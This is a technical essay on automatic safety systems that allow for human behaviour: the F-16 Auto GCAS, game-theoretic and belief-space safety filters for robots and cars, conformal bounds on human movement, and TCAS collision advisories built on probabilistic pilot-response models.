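The comparison with the rudder doublet is not exact, because hitting the ground destroys an aircraft, while briefly exceeding 0.5 g sideways may only use up some of its safety margin. Still, 0.25 seconds is one sixth of the shortest time in which these testers rely on a person.

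An engineer could recalibrate the monitor for a longer lead time by using data from earlier in each unsafe run, but the manoeuvre is too short for this to help much. Suppose an aircraft would exceed the limit 1.2 seconds after the pilot first moves the rudder. With a lead time of 1.5 seconds, the alert would have to come before the manoeuvre began, when a dangerous aircraft and a safe one still look the same. A pilot who needs that much warning has to start with smaller rudder inputs or let a computer abort the manoeuvre.

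### Acting only after a pilot would have acted

Auto GCAS, the system that recovered the F-16 with an unconscious student pilot, waits until after the latest point at which an alert pilot would start the recovery. Its design assumes that if the aircraft is still diving by then, the pilot is not going to act. The designers based the timing on this point rather than on how quickly a pilot responds to a warning.

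Experience with earlier systems supports this approach. Most collision-avoidance systems on fighters only warned the pilot, and Whitcomb and colleagues (2011) argued in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* that any further large fall in accidents would require systems that take control. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) identified excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation of the existing technology in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, because pilots quickly learned to ignore them. A warning system can therefore have an excellent miss rate and still prevent no accidents if pilots ignore its alerts.

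Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g. It starts this manoeuvre when the path, with a safety buffer, meets the terrain in its digital map, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground. The calculation does not need to predict the pilot's next move because it assumes the computer will be flying.

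The 1.5-second criterion from the 1995 pilot study limits how early the recovery may start. In the student's dive, the F-16 lost more than 900 feet per second on average. At that rate, it falls at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds, and the system has to start its recovery within that distance of the last possible point. The criterion happens to match the margin below which flight testers require automatic recovery.

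No single time suits every flight, so pilots can choose between a normal mode and one with smaller buffers for low-level flying. They can also interrupt a recovery, start one themselves or switch the system off. Auto GCAS does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly to pull up. It also inhibits itself when it may be wrong. The FAA VAIL Project's *gcas introduction* gives the example of a system that cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, and so might pull it into the ground.

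Acting this late depends on a powerful recovery. During a 5 g pull-up, roughly 1 g supports the aircraft's weight and 4 g bends its path upwards. A 2 g pull-up leaves only 1 g to bend the path, so at the same speed the aircraft needs about four times the height. Civil autopilots generally stay below 2 g. LeClair and colleagues, who studied how to certify such a system for light aircraft, consider it acceptable for it to take over 4 to 10 seconds before the last moment if the pilot is disoriented. An alert pilot flying low through mountains might find that far too early. An experimental system on a light aircraft nevertheless made few unnecessary recoveries in 61.3 hours of test flights, apparently because it could choose between several escape paths. The flights also revealed critical deficiencies in its software.

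### The operational record

Because Auto GCAS makes no use of the pilot, the US Air Force could test it intensively. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system made about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours before it entered service. But even a perfect record over 1,600 recoveries could not rule out a failure rate of around 1 in 530. LeClair and colleagues conclude that flight tests have to be combined with many simulated runs.

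The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. One of them was diving steeply to fire at a ground target. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, now credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s on its page *Auto GCAS*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The total seems not to have changed since 2023, either because there have been no further saves or because Lockheed Martin has not updated its figure. The head of the company's Israeli division still gave "at least" 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in December 2026, when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US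 Navy also plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, Aviation Week reported in September 2026.

A count of saves is far stronger evidence than any simulation, but it leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and unnecessary recoveries. It therefore cannot confirm AFRL's estimate that the system can prevent 98% of the accidents in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground.

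Counting a save also requires judging what the pilot would otherwise have done. The Mobility Forum's *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022) describes three incidents between 2016 and 2021 in which an automatic system took over an F-22. Lockheed Martin considered one a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counted all three. Flight data can show that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, but not whether the pilot would have pulled up half a second later.

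Even the unconscious student's behaviour changed during the flight. Lockheed Martin's account adds that he came round during the recovery and pulled harder than the system. This helped, but a confused pilot might instead have pushed the nose down or switched the system off. LeClair and colleagues recommend a clear announcement whenever the system takes over, partly so that pilots do not disconnect it when they are in real danger.

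Their proposal for light aircraft also depends on the pilot in other ways. They suggest that the system should fail to clear the terrain less often than an average pilot would with the same time left, which requires an estimate of how well average pilots do. They also want it to reduce the total number of collisions, including any it causes, so the ratio of collisions with the system to collisions without it should be below 1. If 100 aircraft would have crashed without the system, and 10 still crash with it while it causes 2 more crashes, the ratio is 12/100, or 0.12.

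LeClair and colleagues would allow the system to create a risk of collision by mistake once in 100,000 hours of cruising flight. The fatal accident rate for US general aviation was 0.98 per 100,000 hours in 2019, so these mistakes would roughly double it if each one ended in a fatal crash. They expect few to end that way, because a pilot who can see the ground would usually notice the error and take back control. They accept that the safety margin is smaller in cloud, because the pilot would have to check other instruments first.

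## Monitors that guard against the worst a person could do

Auto GCAS does not have to predict the pilot, because its computer takes over the controls. Robot arms and self-driving cars cannot control a worker who reaches across the arm or a pedestrian who crosses the road. Designers of these machines often assume only limits on what the person can do, such as a top speed, and require the machine to stay safe whatever the person does within those limits. In most of this research, the person is near the machine rather than operating it. The same mathematics applies to operators, but they can do more harm, since a driver controls the full power of the car.

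### Safety as a game

Bajcsy and Fisac name dynamic game theory as the core framework for this kind of analysis. The machine tries to avoid failure, while an imaginary opponent controls the person and tries to cause it. Hardly any pedestrian wants to be hit by a car, but a machine that can avoid failure against this opponent is safe around everyone with the same physical limits.

The calculation starts from a *safety margin* g(x), which is negative when the state x is a failure. Suppose that x is the gap in metres between a robot cart and a person in a corridor, and that the cart must stay at least half a metre away. Then g(x) = x − 0.5. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that will occur from now on if both sides play as well as they can. (McPherson and colleagues used a similar function to describe what supervisors believe.) It satisfies

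V(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_h V(x′) },

where u is the machine's action, h is the person's action, and x′ is the state that follows. For each u, the inner minimum finds the h that leads to the worst next state. The maximum then selects the u whose worst outcome is least bad. The outer minimum includes the present margin, because a good position later does not undo a collision now. The safe set contains every state with V(x) ≥ 0. Engineers call this method *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, after the type of equation that replaces the recursion when time is continuous.

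Suppose the cart is reversing away from the person at its top speed of 1 metre per second, towards a door that it can close behind it in four seconds. The person can approach at up to s metres per second, where s is at least 1. The cart's best action is always to reverse at full speed, and the opponent's is always to approach at full speed, so the gap shrinks by s − 1 metres every second. Working backwards from the door, the value is x − 0.5 with no time left, x − 0.5 − (s − 1) with one second left, and

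V(x) = x − 0.5 − 4(s − 1)

with four seconds left. The cart is safe if this is at least zero.

| Assumed top speed of the person (m/s) | Smallest safe gap (m) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 8.5 |

Widening the bound on the person's speed shrinks the safe set. In an endless corridor without a door, no gap between the cart and the person would be safe if the person could move faster than the cart.

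*A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) showed how to solve the continuous version of the game accurately on a computer. In one example, two aircraft must stay five miles apart, and the opponent flies the second. The region from which the opponent can force a violation stretches many miles ahead of the first aircraft but hardly any distance behind it, because aircraft always move forward.

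Their method also lets the opponent see the machine's current action, but not its future ones, before replying. They chose this because overestimating the unsafe region is better than underestimating it. They call this treatment "robust, if potentially pessimistic", and point out that it can be excessively pessimistic about quantities that stay constant or change slowly, since the opponent is allowed to change them instantly.

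The method also needs a lot of computation, because it stores a value for every point on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per quantity, three quantities require a million values and seven require 100 trillion. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could handle four or five quantities, but slowly. The practical limit is still about seven. Researchers use neural networks to approximate larger problems, but this loses the guarantee.

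### The cost of caution

A robot that never moves is often safe but probably not useful. Hsu and colleagues describe milder cases of excessive caution. Early robots that moved among pedestrians sometimes froze, and prototype self-driving cars took the motorway exit because they could not find a safe gap to merge in moderately busy traffic.

A designer could avoid some of this by accepting a small probability of failure. Hsu and colleagues think this is reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but are wary of it for cars. Dangerous events are often rare because they are extreme, so a car could fail every time in some unusual situation and still look safe on average. A worst-case analysis covers unusual situations as long as they lie within the bounds.

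The guarantee therefore holds only while people stay within the assumed bounds. If the cart's designer assumes that people move at no more than 2 metres per second and somebody runs at 3, the guarantee no longer applies. A lower bound makes the cart more useful but excludes more of what people might do, so the designer needs good evidence for it.

### Measuring the person more closely

Many factories surround a robot with a light curtain, which stops it as soon as anybody steps through. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes less restrictive systems that continuously track the person and calculate everywhere their body could reach before the robot stops. These systems allow a robot to keep working with somebody about 20 centimetres away. The calculation needs a model of human movement. The usual one, from the industrial standard ISO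 13855, assumes that any part of the body can move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, so after 0.4 seconds a hand could be anywhere within 80 centimetres of its present position.

Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, replaced this model with predictions from cameras. Their system estimates the positions of 13 joints, such as the wrists and elbows, 25 times a second. From the last two seconds of movement, a neural network predicts the next 0.4 seconds, along with its uncertainty about each joint. The researchers then used conformal prediction to correct the uncertainty, with the score

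distance between the predicted and actual positions ÷ predicted uncertainty.

Each joint has a separate threshold at each moment, intended to cover 99.99% of positions. Multiplying the threshold by the predicted uncertainty gives the radius of a sphere around the joint's predicted position. The sphere grows when the predicted uncertainty is higher, for instance because an arm is hidden from a camera. The robot carries out a movement only if it can stop before touching any region the person might occupy.

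The researchers tested this on recordings of people and compared it with the standard model. They also tried a version with a single threshold, chosen to cover all joints and all moments of a prediction together.

| Method | Median volume (m³) | Joint positions missed, per million | Predictions with at least one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13855 speed limit | 0.686 | 5 | 0.29% |
| Conformal, separate thresholds | 0.090 | 160 | 1.3% |
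| Conformal, single threshold | 0.413 | 1 | 0.05% |

With separate thresholds, the median volume was 7.6 times smaller than under the standard model, but the system missed 32 times as many joint positions. The miss rate was slightly above the requested 100 per million. The single threshold had the fewest misses and still reduced the median volume by 40%. However, its largest regions were bigger than the standard model's, so a robot using it would sometimes be more restricted.

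The comparison favours the standard model in one respect. The researchers removed every test movement faster than 2 metres per second, because the standard assumes that none occur. The standard model's few remaining misses presumably arose because the cameras misjudged the person's starting position. Without the faster movements, the test also doesn't show how the new method handles sudden fast movements, which are the main reason for having a worst-case bound. There is also little evidence about differences between people, because the thresholds came from recordings of one person and the test data from one other.

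A missed joint position is dangerous only if the robot happens to be there. Thumm and colleagues estimated the rate of dangerous failures per hour as

checks per hour × chance of a wrong prediction × chance that a wrong prediction leads to contact.

The robot checks its path 900,000 times an hour, and 1.3% of predictions were wrong. To estimate how often a wrong prediction would lead to dangerous contact, the researchers placed the wrong predictions at random around a simulated robot 265 billion times, which produced four dangerous contacts. Multiplying the number of checks per hour by these two rates gives about 0.18 dangerous failures per million hours. After allowing for sampling error, the researchers put the rate below 0.95 per million hours with 99.999% confidence. Collaborative robots commonly have to meet a safety level that requires a rate below 1 per million hours.

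This result depends heavily on where the simulated person stood. The random placements put the person in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes per hour. If the risk rises in proportion to that time, the bound would exceed the limit for somebody who spent five minutes per hour there. Thumm and colleagues also say that a low failure rate is necessary but not sufficient for certification, partly because their system has no backup hardware. In their trials with a real robot arm, the arm always stopped before the person could reach it.

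### Narrowing the bound by inference

The worst-case game lets the opponent change things a real person cannot. For example, someone crossing a road on foot will not be riding a Segway a moment later. In *Deception Game*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed a safety filter that uses what the machine learns about a person to rule out some of these possibilities.

In their main example, a self-driving car does not know whether the person crossing ahead is a pedestrian or a Segway rider. They call this hidden fact the person's *type*. A pedestrian can move at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, while a Segway rider can reach 8 metres per second, but in one direction only. The car keeps a probability b(θ) for each type θ, and updates it after each observation by Bayes' rule:

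new b(θ) ∝ P(observed movement | θ) × old b(θ).

When the probability of a type falls below a threshold, such as 20%, the filter temporarily ignores movements that only that type could make. Suppose the car starts by treating a pedestrian and a Segway rider as equally likely, then detects two movements that a pedestrian is three times as likely to make as a Segway rider. The probability of a Segway rider falls from 50% to 25% and then to 10%. This is below the threshold, so the car can plan for a top speed of 2 metres per second instead of 8.

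Simply dropping unlikely types would be risky, since the car might not notice its mistake in time. The *belief-space safety filter* therefore treats the probabilities as part of the state. If z contains both the physical state x and the probabilities b, the recursion becomes

V(z) = min{ g(x), max_u min_h V(z′) },

where h can be any movement available to a type that is still above the threshold. The next state z′ includes the updated probabilities. The calculation therefore takes into account that the person may act deceptively, that a dropped type may become likely again, and that the car will need time to respond. (*Deception Game* also requires the car to reach its destination, which adds another term.)

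A car that plans this way may also act to learn which type of person it faces. In one simulated run, the person alternated between movements typical of each type to keep the car unsure. The car steered left, and the way the person moved to block it revealed that they were a pedestrian. Since a pedestrian could not get back quickly enough, the car then turned right and passed safely in front.

The guarantee no longer holds if a person makes a movement that only a dropped type could make. With the threshold at zero, the filter never drops a type, so it works as an ordinary worst-case filter. The more the designer trusts the car's inference, the higher they can set the threshold.

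Hu and colleagues first tested a version with five quantities, small enough to solve accurately on a grid. In 1,000 simulated crossings, neither the worst-case policy nor the belief-space policy failed. The worst-case policy took 6.27 seconds on average, and the belief-space policy took 4.73. A policy that trusted the most likely type was slightly faster, at 4.49 seconds, but failed in 11% of runs. When the simulated person could break the assumption about dropped types, the belief-space policy failed in 3.3% of runs, while the worst-case policy still never failed.

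The full example has 18 quantities: five for the car, two for the person's position, two for the probabilities of each type, and nine for the probabilities of possible destinations. This is far too many for a grid, so Hu and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the policies. The table gives results from 1,000 runs per test. A run counted as incomplete if the car failed or took more than ten seconds.

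| Behaviour of the simulated person | Worst-case policy: failed | Worst-case policy: incomplete | Belief-space policy: failed | Belief-space policy: incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, within the inferred bound | 22.3% | 84.6% | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| Hostile, sometimes outside the inferred bound | 8.1% | 84.4% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| Walking somewhat erratically to a destination | 5.2% | 54.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

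With an ordinary walker, the belief-space policy was safer and far more useful than the worst-case policy, which was so cautious that it didn't finish more than half of the runs. The worst-case policy also failed much more often than in the small version, so a worst-case calculation offers limited protection once a neural network has to approximate it.

The middle row shows the main argument against narrowing the bound. When the person moved in ways the car had ruled out, the belief-space policy failed more than four times as often as the worst-case policy. Oh and colleagues, whose racing filter avoids modelling the driver's intentions, similarly argue that filters that adjust to uncertainty about a person lack clearly defined operating conditions and often fail more.

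### Verifying a filter that learns about people

Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, tests how safe a belief-space filter is when both the neural network and the inference can be wrong. The test uses the same road crossing with 18 quantities and an opponent trained to make the car fail. The opponent learned to keep the car's probabilities close to equal, so that the car could not tell a pedestrian from a Segway rider in time. The car still stayed safe in 94.3% of 1,000 initial runs and finished 99.8%. With a filter that ignored what the car had learned, it stayed safe in 77.7% and finished only 37.6%.

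To certify the filter, Hu drew 20,000 starting situations from the region that the filter considered safe, simulated ten seconds from each, and counted the failures. If the true failure rate is ε, the chance of seeing k or fewer failures in N runs is

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i), summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. Hu looked for a value of ε that makes this chance at most 1 in 100,000. There were 438 failures, which gave a certified safety rate of 97.34%. This is a stronger kind of statement than the average bounds from a handful of stops, because it also limits the chance of having drawn a misleading sample.

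Most of the failures followed mistakes in inference. In 475 of the 20,000 runs, the person moved outside the bound that the car had inferred, and 338 of these runs ended in failure, compared with 100 of the other 19,525. Hu trained a classifier to recognise starting situations in which the inference would probably go wrong, and excluded those. The classifier rejected 4.67% of situations in a test. Among 20,000 runs from the remaining situations there were 107 failures, so the certified rate rose to 99.21%. The usual way to raise the rate is to require a higher value V everywhere, but this also excludes many situations that the car could handle, and requiring a much higher value had raised the rate only to 98.7%.

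The higher rate applies only to the situations the classifier accepts. In the others, the car needs a more cautious filter or some other fallback. For assisted driving, Hu suggests handing control back to the driver. The driver would then face some of the hardest situations, possibly at short notice, so the designer would need a model of how drivers respond.

A certified rate of 99.21% still allows about one failure in 127 encounters. The opponent in these encounters was trying to cause a failure, and Hu expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures than this opponent. An exact solution of the game would guarantee safety against every person within the bounds, but the certificate covers only this one opponent. The certificate also assumes that the filter's actions do not change the distribution of encounters, which is doubtful when people respond to what a car does. Neither study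 involved real pedestrians or cars.

### When the person is the operator

The game has a solution when the person is near the machine but not operating it, because the machine keeps its own controls and can move away. If the operator holds all the controls and the monitor can only warn, the worst possible operator ignores the warning. A driver could accelerate into a wall from any distance, so no starting point would be safe. A worst-case model of the operator is therefore useful only if a computer can take over or the designer assumes a maximum response time for the operator.

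The car in the earlier example travels at 20 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second. Suppose that it can also accelerate by 4 metres per second every second, and that the driver may do anything for up to one second after an alert but will then brake fully. In the worst case, the car covers 22 metres while speeding up to 24 metres per second, then needs another 36 metres to stop. The alert has to come at 58 metres, compared with 45 if the driver holds a steady speed while reacting.

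A safety filter can wait much longer, because it has to allow for the worst driver only until its next chance to act. If it can take over every 0.2 seconds and the brakes respond at once, the same calculation gives about 31 metres. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) develops this idea for filters in general. The method enlarges the unsafe region to include every state from which the current controller, if it were trying to cause a failure, could bring the system into that region within one time step. The controller could be a person or a program, although Borquez tested only a program.

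In that test, a simulated robot drove among four obstacles under a controller that ignored them. Borquez tried time steps between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds, with 100 runs for each. A filter that took over at the edge of the original unsafe region kept the robot safe in 5 to 11 of every 100 runs. With the enlarged region, it kept the robot safe in 67 to 86. The enlarged region allows for one step of worst-case behaviour, but some runs still failed because the original region assumes that the filter can adjust its commands continuously after taking over. In the test, the filter could act only once per time step.

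Designers can also model the game as an automaton, which is a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. The game is then called a *safety game*. An algorithm first removes every unsafe state. It then repeatedly removes any state from which the opponent can force the system into a removed state, whatever the machine does, until no more can be removed. The remaining states are the safe set.

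Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (human-centred cyber-physical systems), used such a game to design driver assistance, treating the driver as one of the parts the machine does not control. The driver was a psychological simulation that followed another car and chose its acceleration from the time gap between them. An algorithm repeatedly queried the simulation and summarised its behaviour in an automaton with 13 states and 52 transitions. The researchers then looked for a strategy that would always keep the car behind the one in front, and found one that leaves the driver alone when the risk is low, gives a hint when it rises, and brakes when it becomes critical.

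This driver is a much weaker opponent than the formal setting suggests. The automaton has 13 states and four inputs, one for each size of time gap it distinguishes. Its 52 transitions therefore give the modelled driver exactly one response to each input in each state. The car in front also follows a set speed profile, so sensor errors are the main source of surprise. The guarantee covers a driver who behaves exactly like the automaton. The researchers propose testing the strategy against the full simulation and adding any behaviour that the automaton missed, but they did not do this in the study. To guard against a real driver, the automaton would need to allow several responses to the same input in each state, and the car would probably have to brake more often.

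## Monitors that treat the operator's response as random

Pilots usually obey an alert, but some obey late and a few do something else. A designer can represent this variation by giving each possible response a probability, rather than assuming the worst case, in which the operator ignores every warning, or a fixed response that is the same in every run. Engineers have developed this approach furthest for airliners, which carry a system that warns of other aircraft and leaves the pilot to carry out the avoiding manoeuvre.

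### How TCAS advises a pilot

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the last protection against a mid-air collision when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. It tracks nearby aircraft by radio and issues two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory draws the pilots' attention to another aircraft. A *resolution advisory* is an instruction, for example to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or faster. TCAS advises only vertical manoeuvres and cannot move the controls.

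TCAS estimates the time left by dividing the distance to the other aircraft by their closing speed. If they are five nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, they have 20 seconds. When both the time and the expected vertical separation are too small, TCAS selects an advisory. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes the steps. TCAS projects the other aircraft along a straight line and its own aircraft through both a climb and a descent. In each projection, the pilot does nothing for exactly five seconds, then accelerates at a quarter of g until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute.

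TCAS chooses the direction that avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if that gives enough separation, and otherwise the direction that gives more separation. It then selects the mildest sufficient advisory, which may be only "do not climb". If the separation later looks too small, TCAS can reverse the advisory or strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute. It allows the pilot 2.5 seconds to respond to these changes.

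Radar recordings show that pilots vary in how quickly and how strongly they respond. TCAS compensates with many hand-written rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that TCAS reduces the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both pilots respond.

In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS advised one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the second crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. According to Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, reversing the second crew's advisory to a climb would have prevented the collision. Developers later changed the rules to handle this situation,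 but the system still predicted a single response from each pilot.

### Advice as a Markov decision process

*Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) replaced the rules with an optimisation in which both the aircraft and the pilot behave randomly. It modelled an encounter as a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states, a set of actions (here, the possible advisories, including no advisory), a cost for each action, and the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′.

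Let J_k(s, a) be the expected total cost of giving advisory a in state s, with k seconds left until the aircraft are close horizontally, if the system chooses the best advisory every second after that. Then

J_k(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × min J_{k−1}(s′, a′),

where C(s, a) is the immediate cost, the sum covers every possible next state s′, and the minimum selects the best next advisory a′. A computer starts at k = 0, when it is clear whether the aircraft are too close, and works backwards. The worst-case game uses the same kind of recursion, but its imaginary opponent always picks the most harmful next state. Here each next state counts in proportion to its probability.

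A *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a penalty of 1. The penalty is 0.01 for an initial alert, 0.01 for a reversal and 0.009 for a strengthening. Each second without an advisory adds a reward of 0.000001, which favours ending an advisory once the danger has passed. With these values, an alert is worth giving only if it lowers the chance of a near mid-air collision by more than about one percentage point.

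The calculation is manageable because the advisories affect only vertical motion. One table covers the difference in altitude, both vertical rates, the current advisory and the pilot's response to it. A separate table gives the probability D_k that the aircraft will come close horizontally in exactly k seconds. In flight, the system adds up D_k × J_k(s, a) for every k up to 39, where J_k(s, a) comes from the vertical table, plus a term for later times. It then issues the advisory with the lowest total. Computing the vertical table took between 2.5 and 11.5 minutes, depending on the model of the pilot.

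### A pilot who may respond at any moment

In the new model, a pilot who hears an initial advisory starts to comply at once with probability 1/6. If the pilot has not yet responded and the advisory stays in force, there is another 1/6 chance one second later, and so on. The probability of a delay of exactly n seconds is therefore

(5/6)ⁿ × 1/6,

which is called a geometric distribution. To find the average delay m, consider the first second. With probability 1/6 the delay is zero. With probability 5/6 a second passes and the pilot is in the same position as before, with an average of m seconds still to go. So

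m = (5/6) × (1 + m),

which gives m = 5. The average matches the delay in TCAS, but the spread is wide. About half of pilots start within three seconds, a third take more than five, and 2.6% take 20 seconds or more. For later changes to the advisory, the chance is 1/4 per second, and the same calculation gives an average of three seconds.

The spread affects when the system should alert. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, and one receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The table shows what happens if the other aircraft stays level and the advisory never changes.

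| Time left at the alert | Separation after a delay of exactly 5 seconds | Longest delay that still gives 100 feet | Chance of a longer delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 461 feet | 19 seconds | 2.6% |
| 20 seconds | 336 feet | 14 seconds | 6.5% |
| 15 seconds | 211 feet | 9 seconds | 16% |

If every pilot took exactly five seconds to respond, any of the three alerts would prevent a near collision, so there would be no reason to give the earliest. If response times are random, waiting ten seconds multiplies the risk by six.

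The random model can also lead to alerts that a fixed delay would rule out. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos explain that if pilots always need five seconds to respond, an alert with less than five seconds left is useless, so the optimised system gives none. But if some pilots might respond immediately, a very late alert is worth trying.

The geometric distribution is an odd model of a pilot's response. Its most likely delay is zero, although nobody can hear an advisory, understand it and move the controls instantly. It also implies that a pilot who has done nothing for ten seconds will take another five on average, the same as one who has just heard the advisory. Its advantage is that the system needs to track only whether the pilot has responded, whereas with a fixed delay it must record how many seconds have passed since each advisory.

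Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer built two versions, which differ in what happens when the advisory changes. In the *linear* model, a pilot follows either the current advisory or none. There are six advisories, counting separately any climb or descent that calls for a sharper response, so the model has 1 + 2 × 6 = 13 states. A pilot who receives a new advisory follows it with probability 1/4 and otherwise follows none, even if the pilot was following the previous one.

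In the *quadratic* model, the pilot may still be following an old advisory. The current advisory and the one the pilot is following can each be any of the six or none, which makes 7 × 7 = 49 states. If the advisory changes to a climb while the pilot is descending, the pilot switches with probability 1/4 and keeps descending with probability 3/4. The pilot may also continue a manoeuvre after the system has ended the advisory.

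Both models are partly reactive, since the pilot starts to comply only after the system gives an advisory. But the probabilities are constant, so in the models a pilot who has heard ten unnecessary advisories that week is as likely to comply as one who has heard none.

### Inferring whether the pilot is complying

The system cannot observe directly whether the pilot is following its advice. It keeps a probability b(s) for each response state s and updates it every second from the aircraft's vertical rate. If a is the advisory, v the previous vertical rate and v′ the new one, Bayes' rule gives

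new b(s′) ∝ p(v′ | v, s′) × Σ T(s, a, s′) × old b(s).

The sum gives the predicted probability of each response state s′ before the new measurement, and the first factor adjusts that prediction by how likely the measurement is if s′ is the true state.

For example, suppose an aircraft in level flight receives an advisory to descend. A complying pilot would accelerate downwards at a quarter of g, which changes the vertical rate by about 8 feet per second each second. If the pilot does not comply, the model predicts random changes with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 feet per second. For simplicity, assume that a complying pilot's acceleration varies by the same amount. After one second, the vertical rate has changed by 6 feet per second downwards. This change is 5.9 times as likely if the pilot is complying than if the pilot is not. The odds of compliance were 1 to 5 beforehand,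 so they become 5.9 to 5, a probability of 54%. After another second with the same change, the probability is 91%. If the vertical rate had not changed at all in the first second, the probability would have fallen below 1%.

This inference works only when compliance requires a visible change. If the pilot was already descending fast enough, the aircraft would move much the same way whether or not the pilot heard the advisory.

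To choose the next advisory, the system averages the costs in its table over the possible response states, weighted by their probabilities. These costs are computed as if the pilot's response were known. The system therefore never gives an advisory to find out whether the pilot is responding, unlike the self-driving car that steered left to learn whether it faced a pedestrian or a Segway rider.

In a simulated encounter that Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer describe, the optimised system advised a descent at 19 seconds. The expected cost of a descent was 0.044, compared with 0.046 for no advisory and 0.055 for a climb, so the decision was close. The system strengthened the advisory two seconds later, and the simulated pilot began to respond three seconds after that. The aircraft passed with 441 feet of vertical separation. TCAS advised the same descent six seconds later than the optimised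 system and then strengthened it, but the aircraft nearly collided.

The inference was slow in this encounter. Ten seconds after the pilot began to respond, the probability of compliance had reached 95%, but by then the system was ending the advisory. The earlier alert probably mattered more than monitoring compliance.

### When to reverse and when to strengthen

The two pilot models lead to different advice once an advisory is in force. Suppose the pilot is following an advisory to descend, but the other aircraft is now below. If the system orders a climb, the linear model gives a 3/4 chance that the pilot stops following any advice. Ending the descent this way is much safer than continuing it. Under the quadratic model, there is a 3/4 chance that the pilot keeps descending towards the other aircraft, so the system has to order the reversal earlier to leave time for the pilot to switch.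 In Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's plots of the best advisory, the system reverses over a larger region of altitudes and times under the quadratic model.

Strengthening shows a sharper difference. When both aircraft are in level flight and the pilot is responding to a descend advisory, the quadratic model has a region in which the system should order a faster descent. The linear model has no such region. A simplified calculation with invented risks shows why. Suppose the chance of a near collision is 10% if the pilot carries on as before, 2% if the pilot descends faster, and 40% if the pilot stops following advice. Ignore any later response. After a strengthening, the risk under the linear model is

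(1/4 × 2%) + (3/4 × 40%) = 30.5%,

so the system should leave a complying pilot alone. Under the quadratic model, it is

(1/4 × 2%) + (3/4 × 10%) = 8%.

That saves two percentage points, or 0.02 in the units of the cost function, which is more than the 0.009 that a strengthening costs.

The quadratic model seems closer to how people behave. The linear model implies that three quarters of pilots who were descending as advised would abandon the manoeuvre when told to descend faster, which seems unlikely. However, the linear model has only about a quarter as many states, so the practical question is whether the quadratic model's extra realism prevents more collisions.

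### Results with three kinds of simulated pilot

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tested four systems on half a million simulated encounters, generated from a model fitted to nine months of US radar data. They had optimised three, one each for the linear pilot, the quadratic pilot and a deterministic pilot with a fixed delay. The fourth was TCAS. They ran each system with each kind of pilot, so most combinations paired a system with a pilot it was not designed for. The table gives near collisions per million encounters.

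| System | Linear pilot | Quadratic pilot | Fixed-delay pilot | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for the linear pilot | 72 | 65 | 59 | 12.9% |
| Optimised for the quadratic pilot | 79 | 67 | 73 | 13.0% |
| Optimised for the fixed-delay pilot | 140 | 93 | 58 | 11.5% |
| TCAS | 269 | 206 | 113 | 47.5% |

The system designed for a fixed delay did very well when pilots responded after that delay, but its rate of near collisions rose by 142% with the linear pilot and by 61% with the quadratic pilot. TCAS, which also predicts a fixed delay, had almost the same percentage increase with the linear pilot. The performance of the system designed for the linear pilot varied much less. It was practically as safe as the fixed-delay system when every pilot took the fixed delay. Compared with the fixed-delay system, it had about half as many near collisions with the linear pilot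 and about 30% fewer with the quadratic pilot.

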